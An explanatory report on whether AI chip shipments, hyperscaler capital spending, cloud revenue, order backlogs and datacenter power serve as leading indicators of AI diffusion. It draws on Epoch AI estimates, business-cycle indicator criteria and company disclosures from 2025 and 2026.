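# Chip shipments, cloud spending and datacenter power as leading indicators of the spread of AI

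## What does it mean for AI to spread, and what is a leading indicator?

AI diffusion is the spread of AI use across people, firms and countries, and the depth of that use. Economists have long tracked the diffusion of older technologies, from electric power to payment cards, and statistical offices now survey households and firms about AI in much the same way. AI models run on specialized chips, many of which the American company Nvidia designs, in datacenters that need large amounts of electricity. The hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta that run very large datacenters, publish their spending every quarter. Forecasters often treat chip shipments, hyperscaler spending and datacenter power as early evidence of how far AI has spread or soon will. Whether they are right depends on what "spread" means and whether these measures reliably change before AI use does.

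### Four meanings of diffusion

A person or firm has access to AI when they can get a working model at a price they can afford. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a funnel that runs from electricity through internet connection and basic digital skills to AI use, with fewer people at each stage. In low-income countries, only 27% of people have reliable internet access, so most people there would gain little from a free chatbot.

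Breadth of use is the share of people or firms that use AI at all. Misra and colleagues estimated it from Microsoft's usage data at about 15% of the world's working-age people in 2025, and 26% in the United States. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* gives a US figure of 62% for May 2026, based on people's own reports. The second US figure is higher partly because use grew and partly because it was counted differently.

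Counts of adopters leave out intensity, which is how much each adopter uses the technology. As Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, point out, a company counts as an adopter when one worker uses a technology and equally when all of them do. For payment cards they prefer to count transactions per head of population, which combines both quantities:

use per person = (users ÷ population) × (use per user)

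The same identity holds for AI, with transactions replaced by tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Suppose 20 million people in a country each use 10,000 tokens a day, and a year later 40 million people use 5,000 each. Breadth has doubled and intensity has halved, but the total is 200 billion tokens a day in both years. Chips and power can reflect only that total, so finding the number of users requires a separate count.

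*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2022) traces much of the nineteenth-century divergence in incomes between countries to technologies reaching some countries late, and much of the twentieth-century divergence to differences in how intensively countries used them. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, reports that the typical delay before a technology reaches a country fell from 50 years (before 1950) to 15 (after 2000), but that intensity of use in developing economies is still only 53% of the level in advanced ones. AI use at work also seems to have spread much further in breadth than in intensity. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) cites an analysis by ActivTrak, which sells workplace monitoring, in which 57% of AI users spent under 1% of their working hours in AI tools, or less than 24 minutes of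 a 40-hour week. Time in a tool is a poor measure of use, though, when an AI agent works unattended.

When people ask whether AI has reached the economy, most mean whether it has changed work or output. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found workers using AI in 23% of firms, mostly for writing, document analysis and search. About 65% limited its use to three tasks or fewer, and only 2% reported cutting jobs. Workers sometimes used AI in firms that had not adopted it, and some firms had adopted it without their workers using it. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, suggest that results lag behind use because firms must first redesign processes and train staff, an investment that builds up slowly.

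Capability diffusion, unlike all of these, is the spread of a given level of AI ability to more developers and users, whether or not total use rises. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models two effects of better algorithms and hardware over time. The access effect is that a developer needs less compute (the computing capacity of AI chips, or the work done with it) to train a model to a given level. The performance effect is that a developer with a fixed budget can reach a higher level. The largest investor therefore reaches a given ability first, and by the time a mid-sized one reaches it, the leader has reached a higher level. Chip totals are a weak guide to this process because each later developer needs less compute than the one before to reach the same level.

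### What makes a good leading indicator

A leading indicator is a measure that regularly changes before the thing forecasters want to predict. The method comes from the study of business cycles. The Conference Board, the research organization that publishes the main US indexes, sorts measures by their timing in its *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook*. Coincident indicators, such as employment, production and sales, move with the economy and define the cycle. Leading indicators, such as new orders, stock prices and housing permits, tend to turn earlier. Lagging indicators, such as the average duration of unemployment, turn later and help confirm that an apparent turn was real.

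Building permits are a leading indicator of new housing because builders in most of the United States need a permit before they can start construction. More than 90% of single-family homes start within two months of the permit, according to *Housing Starts and Building Permits*, a page from the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB). *Housing Starts*, from the newsletter calculatedrisk, reports from Census data that single-family homes finished in 2025 took 7.5 months to build, down from a record 8.6 months in 2023, when builders were still short of materials. Apartment buildings took 16.5 months. Even with this clear causal link, the lead time varies with the type of building and the state of supply.

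Permits also overstate the construction that follows. The Census Bureau's *New Residential Construction Data Relationships between Permits, Starts, and Completions* shows that in 2022 construction began on 20.6% fewer apartments than permits had authorized. Builders had abandoned or redesigned some projects and had not yet begun others. Part of the gap arose because permit offices often classify townhouses as apartments and the Census Bureau reclassifies them. Completions that year were 32.7% below starts, almost entirely because unfinished buildings were piling up. A gap between chips sold and chips in use may likewise reflect cancellations, delays or differences in definitions.

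In 1938, the economists Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns described the ideal indicator, and Moore (1950) restated their criteria in *Criteria for Selecting Indicators*. Its data would cover at least half a century, lead each revival by the same interval, move without erratic jumps, and relate to business activity in a way that gives reason to expect the pattern to last. They found no series that met all these criteria. A usable indicator has to come reasonably close, with a stable lead time, few false signals (moves not followed by the predicted change), few missed turns, and a causal reason for the link.

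It is hard to reduce false signals without missing more turning points. One old rule treats three straight monthly declines in the Conference Board's leading index as a warning of recession. The index had thirteen such runs between 1959 and 2000, and the Conference Board classes four of them as false. Requiring four straight declines removes two of those false signals. But by the Conference Board's count, the stricter rule also picks up only three of the period's six recessions, and in two of those three the index began to decline no earlier than the recession began.

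AI infrastructure does best on the causal test. Nobody can run a model without chips and power, so capacity has to exist before use can grow, although more capacity doesn't guarantee more use. The record is too short to say much about the other tests. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research institute that tracks AI trends, goes back to 2022 for Nvidia and to 2023 or 2024 for other designers. Company accounts are mostly quarterly, and the Conference Board excludes quarterly series because they appear too late.

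Moore accepted only series that also fell in contractions, because a series with a strong upward trend will seem to agree with every expansion. Chip sales and AI use have both climbed steeply since 2022, so they would correlate whether or not one predicts the other. Until AI use clearly slows, there is no turning point to test whether chip sales change direction first.

### From financing to economic effect

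Eight steps connect an investor's money to a change in the economy. A company secures financing, orders chips, takes delivery, installs them in a building with enough power, and starts running them. Part of the resulting computing capacity serves users, part of that service does useful work, and some of that work changes costs, output or jobs. The timings below are approximate and describe the United States.

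| Link | What outsiders can observe | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Financing | Capital expenditure (capex: spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings), bond issues, spending plans | Plans up to a year ahead; actual spending three to six weeks after the quarter |
| Chip order | Purchase commitments in company accounts, where companies disclose them | Three to six weeks after the quarter |
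| Delivery | Chip designers' revenue; estimates of units sold from Epoch AI | About a month after the quarter; estimates later |
| Installation with power | Interconnection requests (applications to connect a large load to the grid), building permits, satellite images | Irregular; requests often come years before power flows |
| Running capacity | Electricity sales, which mix datacenters with other commercial customers; occasional company statements | About two months for monthly electricity data |
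| Capacity serving users | No regular figure; outside estimates | Irregular |
| Useful work | Adoption surveys, usage telemetry, some token counts | From every two weeks to once a year |
| Economic effect | GDP, productivity and employment statistics | First GDP estimate about a month after the quarter; revisions for years |

Cloud companies also publish an order backlog, the contracted revenue they have not yet earned. Some of these contracts are to rent capacity that does not yet exist.

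The number of AI chips sold can be much larger than the number running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. If chips take one quarter to go into service, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s were running at that date, and if they take two quarters, about 12 million. The delay also varies. In May 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it said weeks. Nvidia may also record a sale before the cloud company has the hardware, for instance when the chips go first to a server maker.

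Chips in operation are used either for training, which builds a model, or for inference, which runs a finished model to produce outputs. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) count experiments and the production of artificial training data as training, because they serve to improve models rather than to answer customers' requests. Inference is more closely tied to diffusion. Outsiders can hardly see how computing is split between the two, so Korinek and McKelvey had to assume, from anecdotal evidence, that each takes about half.

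The economic effect of AI is also hard to observe because a new datacenter adds to GDP during construction, apart from the value of imported equipment. AI can therefore raise GDP before anyone new uses it. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) expects revenue from computing and AI services to add a similar amount to GDP once the new datacenters are fully operating. So far, Korinek and McKelvey find that the investment shows up clearly in the statistics but the effects of using AI barely do. Much AI output also goes into other firms' products, and GDP does not count such inputs separately.

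### Units, stocks and flows

H100-equivalents (H100e) measure the computing speed of AI chips as a multiple of the speed of the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, a low-precision arithmetic common in AI, by the H100's rate, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 by this measure, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. The measure relies on specified peak speeds, but real performance also depends on memory and the connections between chips, both of which have improved in newer generations.

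Gigawatts measure power, the rate at which a site draws electricity, and gigawatt-hours measure energy, the total it uses over time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had 1.9 gigawatts of datacenter capacity at the end of 2025. That capacity would use about 16,600 gigawatt-hours in a year at full load, or about 10,000 at 60% load. Newer chips do more with each watt, so a gigawatt now supports more compute. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI imply roughly 0.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e) per gigawatt in 2023 and 0.9 million in 2025. A whole datacenter draws about twice the rated power of its AI chips, so the chip ratings alone understate the load on the grid.

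Estimates of AI's growth can vary widely with the unit used. For the United States in 2025, Korinek and McKelvey estimate that spending on AI compute grew by 142%, compute in H100e by 214%, and quality-adjusted output by more than 2,000%. None of these figures measures growth in the number of users. Quality-adjusted output grew so much mainly because the price of a token from a model of given ability was falling so fast.

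A stock is a quantity at one date, such as chips installed or gigawatts connected. A flow is a quantity over a period, such as chips sold in a quarter, gigawatt-hours used or tokens produced. Epoch AI's totals imply sales of about 4 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, on top of a stock of about 16 million. If sales had halved to 2 million in the next quarter, the stock would still have grown by 10%, from 20 million to 22 million, leaving aside chips that wear out. AI use depends on the stock and how heavily its owners use it, so a fall in shipments need not mean a fall in use.

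Forecasters like these figures partly because they come out often and are expensive to fake. A survey respondent loses nothing by exaggerating, whereas a company that reports billions of dollars of chip purchases has to pay for the chips and satisfy its auditors. (Announcing a future datacenter takes far less money.) The figures come out before some surveys but not all. The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI every two weeks since 2023, which is more often than any company publishes accounts. Chip orders are useful mainly because they are for capacity that nobody can use yet, while even a prompt survey mostly records what people already do.

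## What do chip shipments show?

Chip designers publish their revenue every quarter but rarely say how many AI chips they have sold, so analysts have to estimate the number from revenue. Epoch AI does this for Nvidia and several smaller designers, then converts the counts to H100e to add them up.

### From revenue to a number of chips

For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with revenue from AI computing hardware, about $102 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025, and subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services. It splits the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors about the product mix, and divides each model's revenue by an average price. In the quarter to January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. At $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, that is 260,000 to 330,000 chips. Each counts as about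 2.5 H100e, so the quarter's Blackwell sales equal 660,000 to 840,000 H100e.

Outsiders had one good chance to check the method in late 2025, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Converted to H100e, the model's combined total was about 7% too low, which is close for an outside estimate. But the Hopper estimate depends heavily on the assumed price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, which corresponds to 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000.

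Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI's estimate starts from Broadcom's revenue. Google probably spent about $12 billion on TPUs in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that a TPUv7 costs Google about $12,000, based on manufacturing costs plus Broadcom's likely profit margin. Other analysts' estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000. At $8,000, the same spending would buy 50% more chips than at $12,000.

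Amazon's Trainium chips have been the hardest to count. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of datacenters, that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon put the number at just over 1.4 million, so the estimate was too high by a factor of 1.8. For most chips, Epoch AI gives 90% intervals that extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central figure.

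The quarterly figures are less reliable than the totals. Epoch AI knows Amazon's total but has to assume fairly steady growth to divide it into quarters, so a sudden fall in Amazon's deliveries might not appear in the series at all. This is a serious weakness for forecasters who want to use the series to spot turning points. Epoch AI also spreads Nvidia's sales evenly within each fiscal quarter to convert them to calendar quarters.

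### What H100e leaves out

The table gives approximate prices for 2025 and conversion factors, both based on Epoch AI's figures. The prices for Google's and Amazon's chips are what those companies pay their suppliers.

| Chip | H100e per chip | Price per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1.0 | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Nvidia Blackwell (GB200 system) | 2.5 | $37,000 | $15,000 |
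| Nvidia H20, made for China | 0.15 | $11,000 | $76,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | 2.3 | $12,000 | $5,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 0.26 | $8,500 | $33,000 |

A billion dollars buys about 39,000 H100e of Hopper chips or about 190,000 H100e of TPUv7s, so converting spending into computing capacity requires knowing which chips the money bought.

The H20 looks very expensive for its peak speed. Nvidia made it slower to comply with American export controls, and Chinese buyers still paid more than 40% of an H100's price for 15% of an H100's peak speed. They probably paid part of the premium because they had few alternatives. But they were also paying for features that peak speed doesn't measure, especially memory.

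To produce each token, a chip has to read much of the model from memory, and it often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. The H200 differs from the H100 mainly in having better memory, with 141 gigabytes against 80, yet both count as one H100e. Large models also run across many chips, so the speed of the links between them matters. Nvidia's newer racks connect 72 chips closely enough to share one job, but H100e doesn't account for these connections.

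Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index that covers memory and communication between chips as well as peak speed. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, found that capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. H100e may therefore understate how quickly the capacity to serve users is growing, at least for agents.

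For some Chinese chips, even the peak speed is uncertain. Published figures for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and Huawei has published no 8-bit figure for the newer 910C. Epoch AI assumes the 910C's 8-bit speed is twice its 16-bit speed.

### How fast sales are growing, and who buys

The total stock of AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A summary of that work, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Growth in the capacity sold each quarter has slowed. Epoch AI puts it at roughly sixfold for 2023, while Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found a rate of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the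 stock will eventually grow at the same rate.

There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI finds that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Single quarters are a poor guide in any case. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of sales by designer, puts Google's shipments at just under 1 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that they were still about 1 million in the second quarter of 2026, then doubled to 2 million in the third. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from a switch to more powerful chips. Demand for AI is unlikely to have changed so abruptly.

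Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates Google's holding at 5.0 million H100 equivalents (90% interval 4.3 to 5.9 million) and Meta's at 2.3 million (1.9 to 2.8 million).

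Nvidia doesn't name the buyers behind these figures, saying only that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its datacenter revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then adjusts the shares to fit each company's capital expenditure (capex). For example, it raised Meta's share for 2025 from 11% to about 13% because Meta's capex had grown so quickly. The ownership figures therefore depend partly on capex, so a forecaster learns less than it seems from finding that the two agree.

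### How many of the chips are running?

The gap between the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI counts as sold by the end of 2025 and the 12 to 16 million in operation follows almost entirely from how fast the stock is growing. If every chip takes the same time to install, the chips running today are those sold up to that long ago:

running stock = sold stock × g^(−L)

Here g is the factor by which the sold stock grows in a year, and L is the delay in years. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so g is about 3. A delay of one quarter gives 20 million × 3^(−0.25), or 15.2 million, and a delay of two quarters gives 20 million × 3^(−0.5), or 11.5 million. Epoch AI's figures are slightly higher because it used its estimates of past sales instead of a smooth curve. If the stock had only doubled, the same delays would leave 16.8 million and 14.1 million running.

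On these assumptions, chip sales give a forecaster only three to six months' notice of new computing capacity. At the end of 2025, buyers had 4 to 8 million H100e that would start running over that period.

A steady delay doesn't affect the growth rate, because the running stock follows the same curve a little later, but a changing delay does. In a year when the sold stock tripled, the same sales figures would be consistent with the running stock growing only 2.3-fold, if the delay lengthened from one quarter to two, or almost fourfold, if it shortened from two quarters to one.

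Using one typical delay for all chips also causes errors. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of an industry's chips wait a year and the rest go straight into service. With 20 million H100e sold and the stock tripling annually, a uniform one-year delay implies 6.7 million are running. The correct figure is 11.1 million, because a third of the chips in the newest and largest batches are already running.

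There is little direct evidence on delays. Epoch AI assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters, so its estimates have wide ranges even for single companies. It estimates that 3.4 million of Google's 5.0 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 2.6 to 4.6 million.

### Idle, retired and missing chips

When Nvidia sells chips to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, part of the delay comes before installation, because the server makers must first assemble and ship the machines.

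The best-documented industry-wide delay came in early 2025, when racks of Nvidia's GB200 systems overheated. Cloud companies had received many of these servers but, according to press reports, could not use them for months. The GB200 uses Blackwell chips, which made up nearly 70% of Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware in the quarter to April 2025, but nobody has published a count of the idle chips. The problem did not show up in sales. Epoch AI argues that a lasting bottleneck would eventually reduce sales, since customers won't keep buying chips they can't install. That is reasonable, but a fall in sales would reveal the bottleneck only in hindsight, and customers may stockpile chips for a while to secure future supply.

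Chips can also wait for a building or for power. No public total exists for these chips either, but some trackers now group chips by stage. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), for instance, sorts each owner's Nvidia chips into deployed, installing and announced. Even well-known sites are hard to follow month by month. The AI company xAI had 100,000 Hopper chips running at its Colossus site in Memphis by September 2024 and another 100,000 by about February 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of the share of the second batch in service at the end of December 2024 ranges from 39% to 95%.

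The retirement of old chips matters much less, for now. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its total, and it puts a chip's likely working life at three to six years. If the stock triples every year, chips more than three years old make up at most one twenty-seventh of it, or about 4%. If growth slowed to 50% a year and stayed there, their share would approach 30%, and leaving out retirements would seriously inflate the total.

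Large-scale smuggling of export-controlled chips could badly distort comparisons between countries without affecting the global trend. Epoch AI estimates China's stock of Nvidia chips from the company's reported sales there and does not explicitly count smuggled ones. A smuggled H100 is still in the world total, because Nvidia recorded its sale, but the ownership data will probably list it under the wrong country. If 100,000 smuggled H100s reached China, they would be 0.5% of the world's stock but would equal almost a fifth of the capacity that Huawei added in 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at 530,000 H100e (450,000 to 620,000).

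Estimates of legal production in China disagree even more. For 2025, the US Commerce Department put Huawei's output at 200,000 Ascend chips, while Epoch AI estimated about 800,000, with most of that figure based on work by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The lower estimate may exclude chips with imported parts, which Huawei used until the US tightened its controls.

Some chips never reach a customer. AMD took an $800 million charge in the second quarter of 2025 after new export rules blocked a chip it had designed for China. Counting chips produced rather than chips sold would overstate capacity in such cases.

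### Shortages hide changes in demand

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, joined by an advanced packaging process. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does most of this packaging. The scarcest of these inputs limits how many chips can be made. If chipmakers can make 100 chips and customers want 150, demand can fall by a third before shipments change. Shipments can also rise with no change in demand because a new packaging line has opened.

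During a memory shortage, shipments measured in H100e can fall even as customers switch to a chip they prefer. The memory in 100 H100s is enough for only 57 H200s, so if memory were the limit, a complete switch from the H100 to the H200 would cut shipments by 43% in H100e.

Amazon's chips suggest that output can follow these limits closely. In February 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that Amazon would get 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Epoch AI's later estimate, which relies on Amazon's own total, is also about 1.1 million. A forecaster with the packaging figures could therefore have predicted the year's shipments without knowing anything about demand for AI. Packaging may still not have been the constraint, since Amazon may have reserved only as much as it needed.

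AI chips still appeared to be in short supply in late 2026. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated in November, describes demand as still exceeding supply, and Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. When supply is short, rental prices are probably more informative than shipments. According to Epoch AI, the hourly cost of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% by May 2026 since the start of the year. Scarcity can also lead customers to order more than they need, as Cisco's customers did around 2000.

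Not every chip designer was short of supply. AMD's revenue from AI chips fell from about $1.8 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to around $1 billion two quarters later, even though demand for AI was growing quickly. The fall was partly due to export controls and partly due to weak demand for AMD's new model. One designer's sales can fall because customers prefer a competitor's chips, so only the combined sales of all designers are a guide to the industry.

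### Capacity, location and purpose

Shipments are good evidence that potential computing capacity is growing, and of roughly how fast. If the stock triples every year, an estimate that is 1.5 times too high will match the true stock only about four and a half months later. If every estimate is off by the same proportion, the growth rate is still correct. Even at the low end of the 90% interval, the stock grows 2.7-fold a year.

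Chip shipments are weak evidence of where computing capacity is located. Epoch AI's ownership data covers companies, and a company based in the United States can install its chips in any country that allows it. Shipments also don't show who controls a chip after the sale. In May 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, from SpaceX, which had acquired xAI. The deal moved a large block of capacity from one AI developer to another without any chip designer recording a sale.

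It is just as hard to infer what a chip is used for, because the same model of chip can train an AI system, answer questions or choose which advertisements people see. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) draws on power disclosures, financial filings and analysts' reports to estimate how much compute the leading developers use, because sales data don't show this. Sales data also don't show whether a chip is busy or idle.

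## What do capital spending, cloud revenue and order backlogs show?

Companies that buy AI chips report their order backlogs, capital spending and cloud revenue. Backlogs can grow before a company buys the chips, capital spending includes the purchase, and cloud revenue, the money customers pay for computing, follows once the chips are running. All three are measured in dollars, so they change with prices as well as capacity, and none cleanly separates AI from the rest of a company's business.

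### Capital expenditure

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion in capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon spent $78.7 billion and Google $51.4 billion, each more than double the year before. Meta's spending rose 80% to $34.9 billion. That leaves at least $45 billion for Microsoft, which implies growth of only about 30%.

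Microsoft's slower growth may partly reflect a change in its accounting. Its capex includes finance leases, which cover most of an asset's life and are treated much like purchases, but not operating leases, which are closer to ordinary rent. In July 2026 Microsoft extended the estimated life of its datacenters from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease now covers only 60% of that life instead of all of it, so more of Microsoft's future leases will be operating leases. Microsoft therefore cut its 2026 capex forecast to about $175 billion, though its investment plans had not otherwise changed. In October it cut the forecast again, to $170 billion, because other companies were delivering capacity to it late. A forecaster could have mistaken either cut for weaker demand.

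Some datacenters don't count toward their user's capital spending during construction. Meta owns 20% of two projects in Louisiana and Texas that are together expected to cost $41 billion. Its partners bear about $33 billion of that, and Meta will start leasing the datacenters in 2028 and 2029.

Companies record capex roughly when they pay for equipment or when a finance lease begins. The delay before customers use the equipment depends on what the company bought. About 65% of Google's infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which can be running within months, and 35% on datacenters, which take much longer. Dubach (2026), in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, assumes that capex starts to earn revenue after 18 to 24 months. Companies make purchase commitments before they record the capex. At the end of September, Google had committed to buy $924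 billion of infrastructure, inventory and other supplies over several years, more than four times its expected capex for 2026.

Not all of this money is for AI. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of its capex, or 65%, and the rest went to its other businesses, such as retail. Cloud spending itself pays for both AI and ordinary computing. About two-thirds of Microsoft's capex between April and June went on short-lived assets, mainly processors for both uses. Dubach estimated that $400–500 billion (58–72%) of the roughly $690 billion that five hyperscalers (these four and Oracle) planned to spend in 2026 was additional spending on AI.

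Rising prices also inflate capex growth. Microsoft attributed part of its spending to more expensive components, and a company that pays 10% more for the same servers reports 10% more capex without gaining any capacity.

Capex also depends on how easily companies can borrow. In the year to September 2026, the four companies had $62 billion of free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending. That was 70% less than in the previous year, and the third-quarter figure was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. If lenders became more cautious, capex could fall while demand for AI was still rising.

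### Cloud revenue and who pays it

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports an estimate by the market research firm Synergy Research Group that cloud revenue reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 55% in a year. Revenue was $46 billion at AWS (up 39%), $33.2 billion at Microsoft's Azure (up 48%) and $30.7 billion at Google Cloud (up 103%). The market total covers rented computing, platforms for building software, and private clouds that a provider hosts for one customer, according to Synergy's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase*.

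Cloud companies record revenue as they provide the service, so cloud revenue is closer to a coincident indicator than a leading one. It may also reflect reservations more than use. CoreWeave earned 98% of its third-quarter revenue under take-or-pay contracts, in which customers pay for reserved capacity whether or not they use it.

When capacity is short, revenue growth also depends heavily on how quickly providers can build. Microsoft couldn't meet demand in the quarter to June, and it quickly sold the extra capacity it brought online early. It warned investors that Azure's growth can vary from quarter to quarter with the timing of new capacity. Google now also supplies its TPU chips for use outside its own datacenters, as ServerNews' *AWS нарастила выручку на 39 %, но ускорили развитие и конкуренты* (2026) describes. This adds to its cloud revenue without adding to the computing that Google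 itself runs.

Cloud companies seldom publish their AI revenue separately. Dubach reports that in spring 2026 it was running at about $37 billion a year for Microsoft and $15 billion a year for AWS. AWS's total revenue was $33 billion in a single quarter of 2025, so AI was around a tenth of its business. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, argues that customers who spend on AI also buy more ordinary computing and storage. If so, the AI figure understates how much cloud revenue depends on AI.

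Much of the AI revenue comes from AI developers rather than ordinary firms. OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue between July and September 2026, up from an average of $6 billion a quarter in the previous fiscal year, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). The $10 billion equals about 30% of Azure's revenue, though it also includes payments under revenue-sharing agreements.

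Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI sales at about 70%, or $24.1 billion, for the fiscal year to June 2026. That would leave only about $10 billion from all other customers. Microsoft says nearly 90% of its cloud revenue that year came from customers other than the leading AI developers. Both figures can be right, because the cloud total of $214 billion includes office software and ordinary computing. The $10 billion is therefore a better guide to how much AI ordinary firms are buying from Microsoft.

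OpenAI pays for computing whether it uses the servers to answer customers' questions or to train a model that nobody can use yet. If an AI developer doubles its research budget and spends the extra money on rented chips, cloud revenue rises at once, but the number of firms using AI stays the same. AI use can also spread without raising cloud revenue, for example when a bank gives 10,000 employees a chatbot that runs on capacity the developer has already reserved.

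*Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's quarterly revenue rose by $2.3 billion in a year, with about 90% of the increase coming from existing customers. A few large customers were renting more, so this growth is only weak evidence that AI was reaching new organizations.

Synergy now also counts AI developers as sellers of cloud services. Its ten largest providers include Anthropic, with 2% of the market, and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, with 3%. Its figures may therefore count the same demand twice. If a customer pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays $60 of it to AWS for computing, the two companies' revenues add up to $160, unless Synergy subtracts the payment between them.

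Sales of AI products to businesses track adoption more closely. By mid-2026 Microsoft had sold more than 30 million seats for its AI assistant, Copilot. Each seat corresponds to a particular employee at a particular firm, though it doesn't prove that the employee uses Copilot.

### Order backlogs

CoreWeave had a backlog of $132.5 billion at the end of September 2026 and revenue of $3.66 billion in that quarter. At that rate, it would need 36 quarters, or nine years, to work through its contracts. To deliver sooner, it would have to build up to far more capacity than it has now.

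A backlog rises when a customer signs a contract and falls as the company provides the service, so it is the earliest of the three measures. Most companies report remaining performance obligations, an accounting total for services they have promised but not yet delivered. CoreWeave also publishes its own "revenue backlog", which is almost the same. *Revenue Backlog vs RPO* (Sean, 2026) shows that the two can differ widely at other companies. IREN, which also rents out AI infrastructure, had a backlog of $20.3 billion, mostly leases that the accounting total excludes.

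Signed contracts can also change. CoreWeave subtracts an estimate of the revenue it will lose through late delivery. In the third quarter, it reclassified $1.9 billion of advance payments because the contracts behind them had become cancellable.

A single contract can dominate the figures. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* gives a backlog of $392 billion at the end of September 2025, $625 billion at the end of December and $627 billion at the end of March 2026. Growth in new bookings fell from 230% to −4% between the last two of those quarters. *Microsoft's (NASDAQ: MSFT) $677 Billion Backlog Signals AI Ambition* (Scott, 2026) puts the backlog at $677 billion by September 2026, up 73% from a year earlier but $1 billion lower than in June.

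The part of a backlog due soon is a better guide than the total. Microsoft expected to earn about 30% of its June backlog, or roughly $200 billion, within 12 months. That part had grown 37% in a year, while the part due later had grown 112%.

Microsoft's backlog grew 84% in the year to June, to $678 billion, but would have grown only 25% without OpenAI. The backlog had been $368 billion a year earlier, so even if none of that was OpenAI's, the other customers' part could have grown to no more than about $460 billion. OpenAI must therefore have accounted for at least about $218 billion of the June total, or close to a third. But Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI did not increase between March and June, because the backlog's $51 billion rise in that period came entirely from customers other than the leading AI developers.

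Other suppliers' biggest customers are harder to identify. Two customers provided 54% of CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue, but its filings identify them only by letters, which can refer to different companies from one period to the next. Anthropic's share of the large backlogs is less clear than OpenAI's. Dubach assumes that Anthropic accounts for about $7 billion of AWS's $15 billion in yearly AI revenue, but Amazon has not disclosed a figure.

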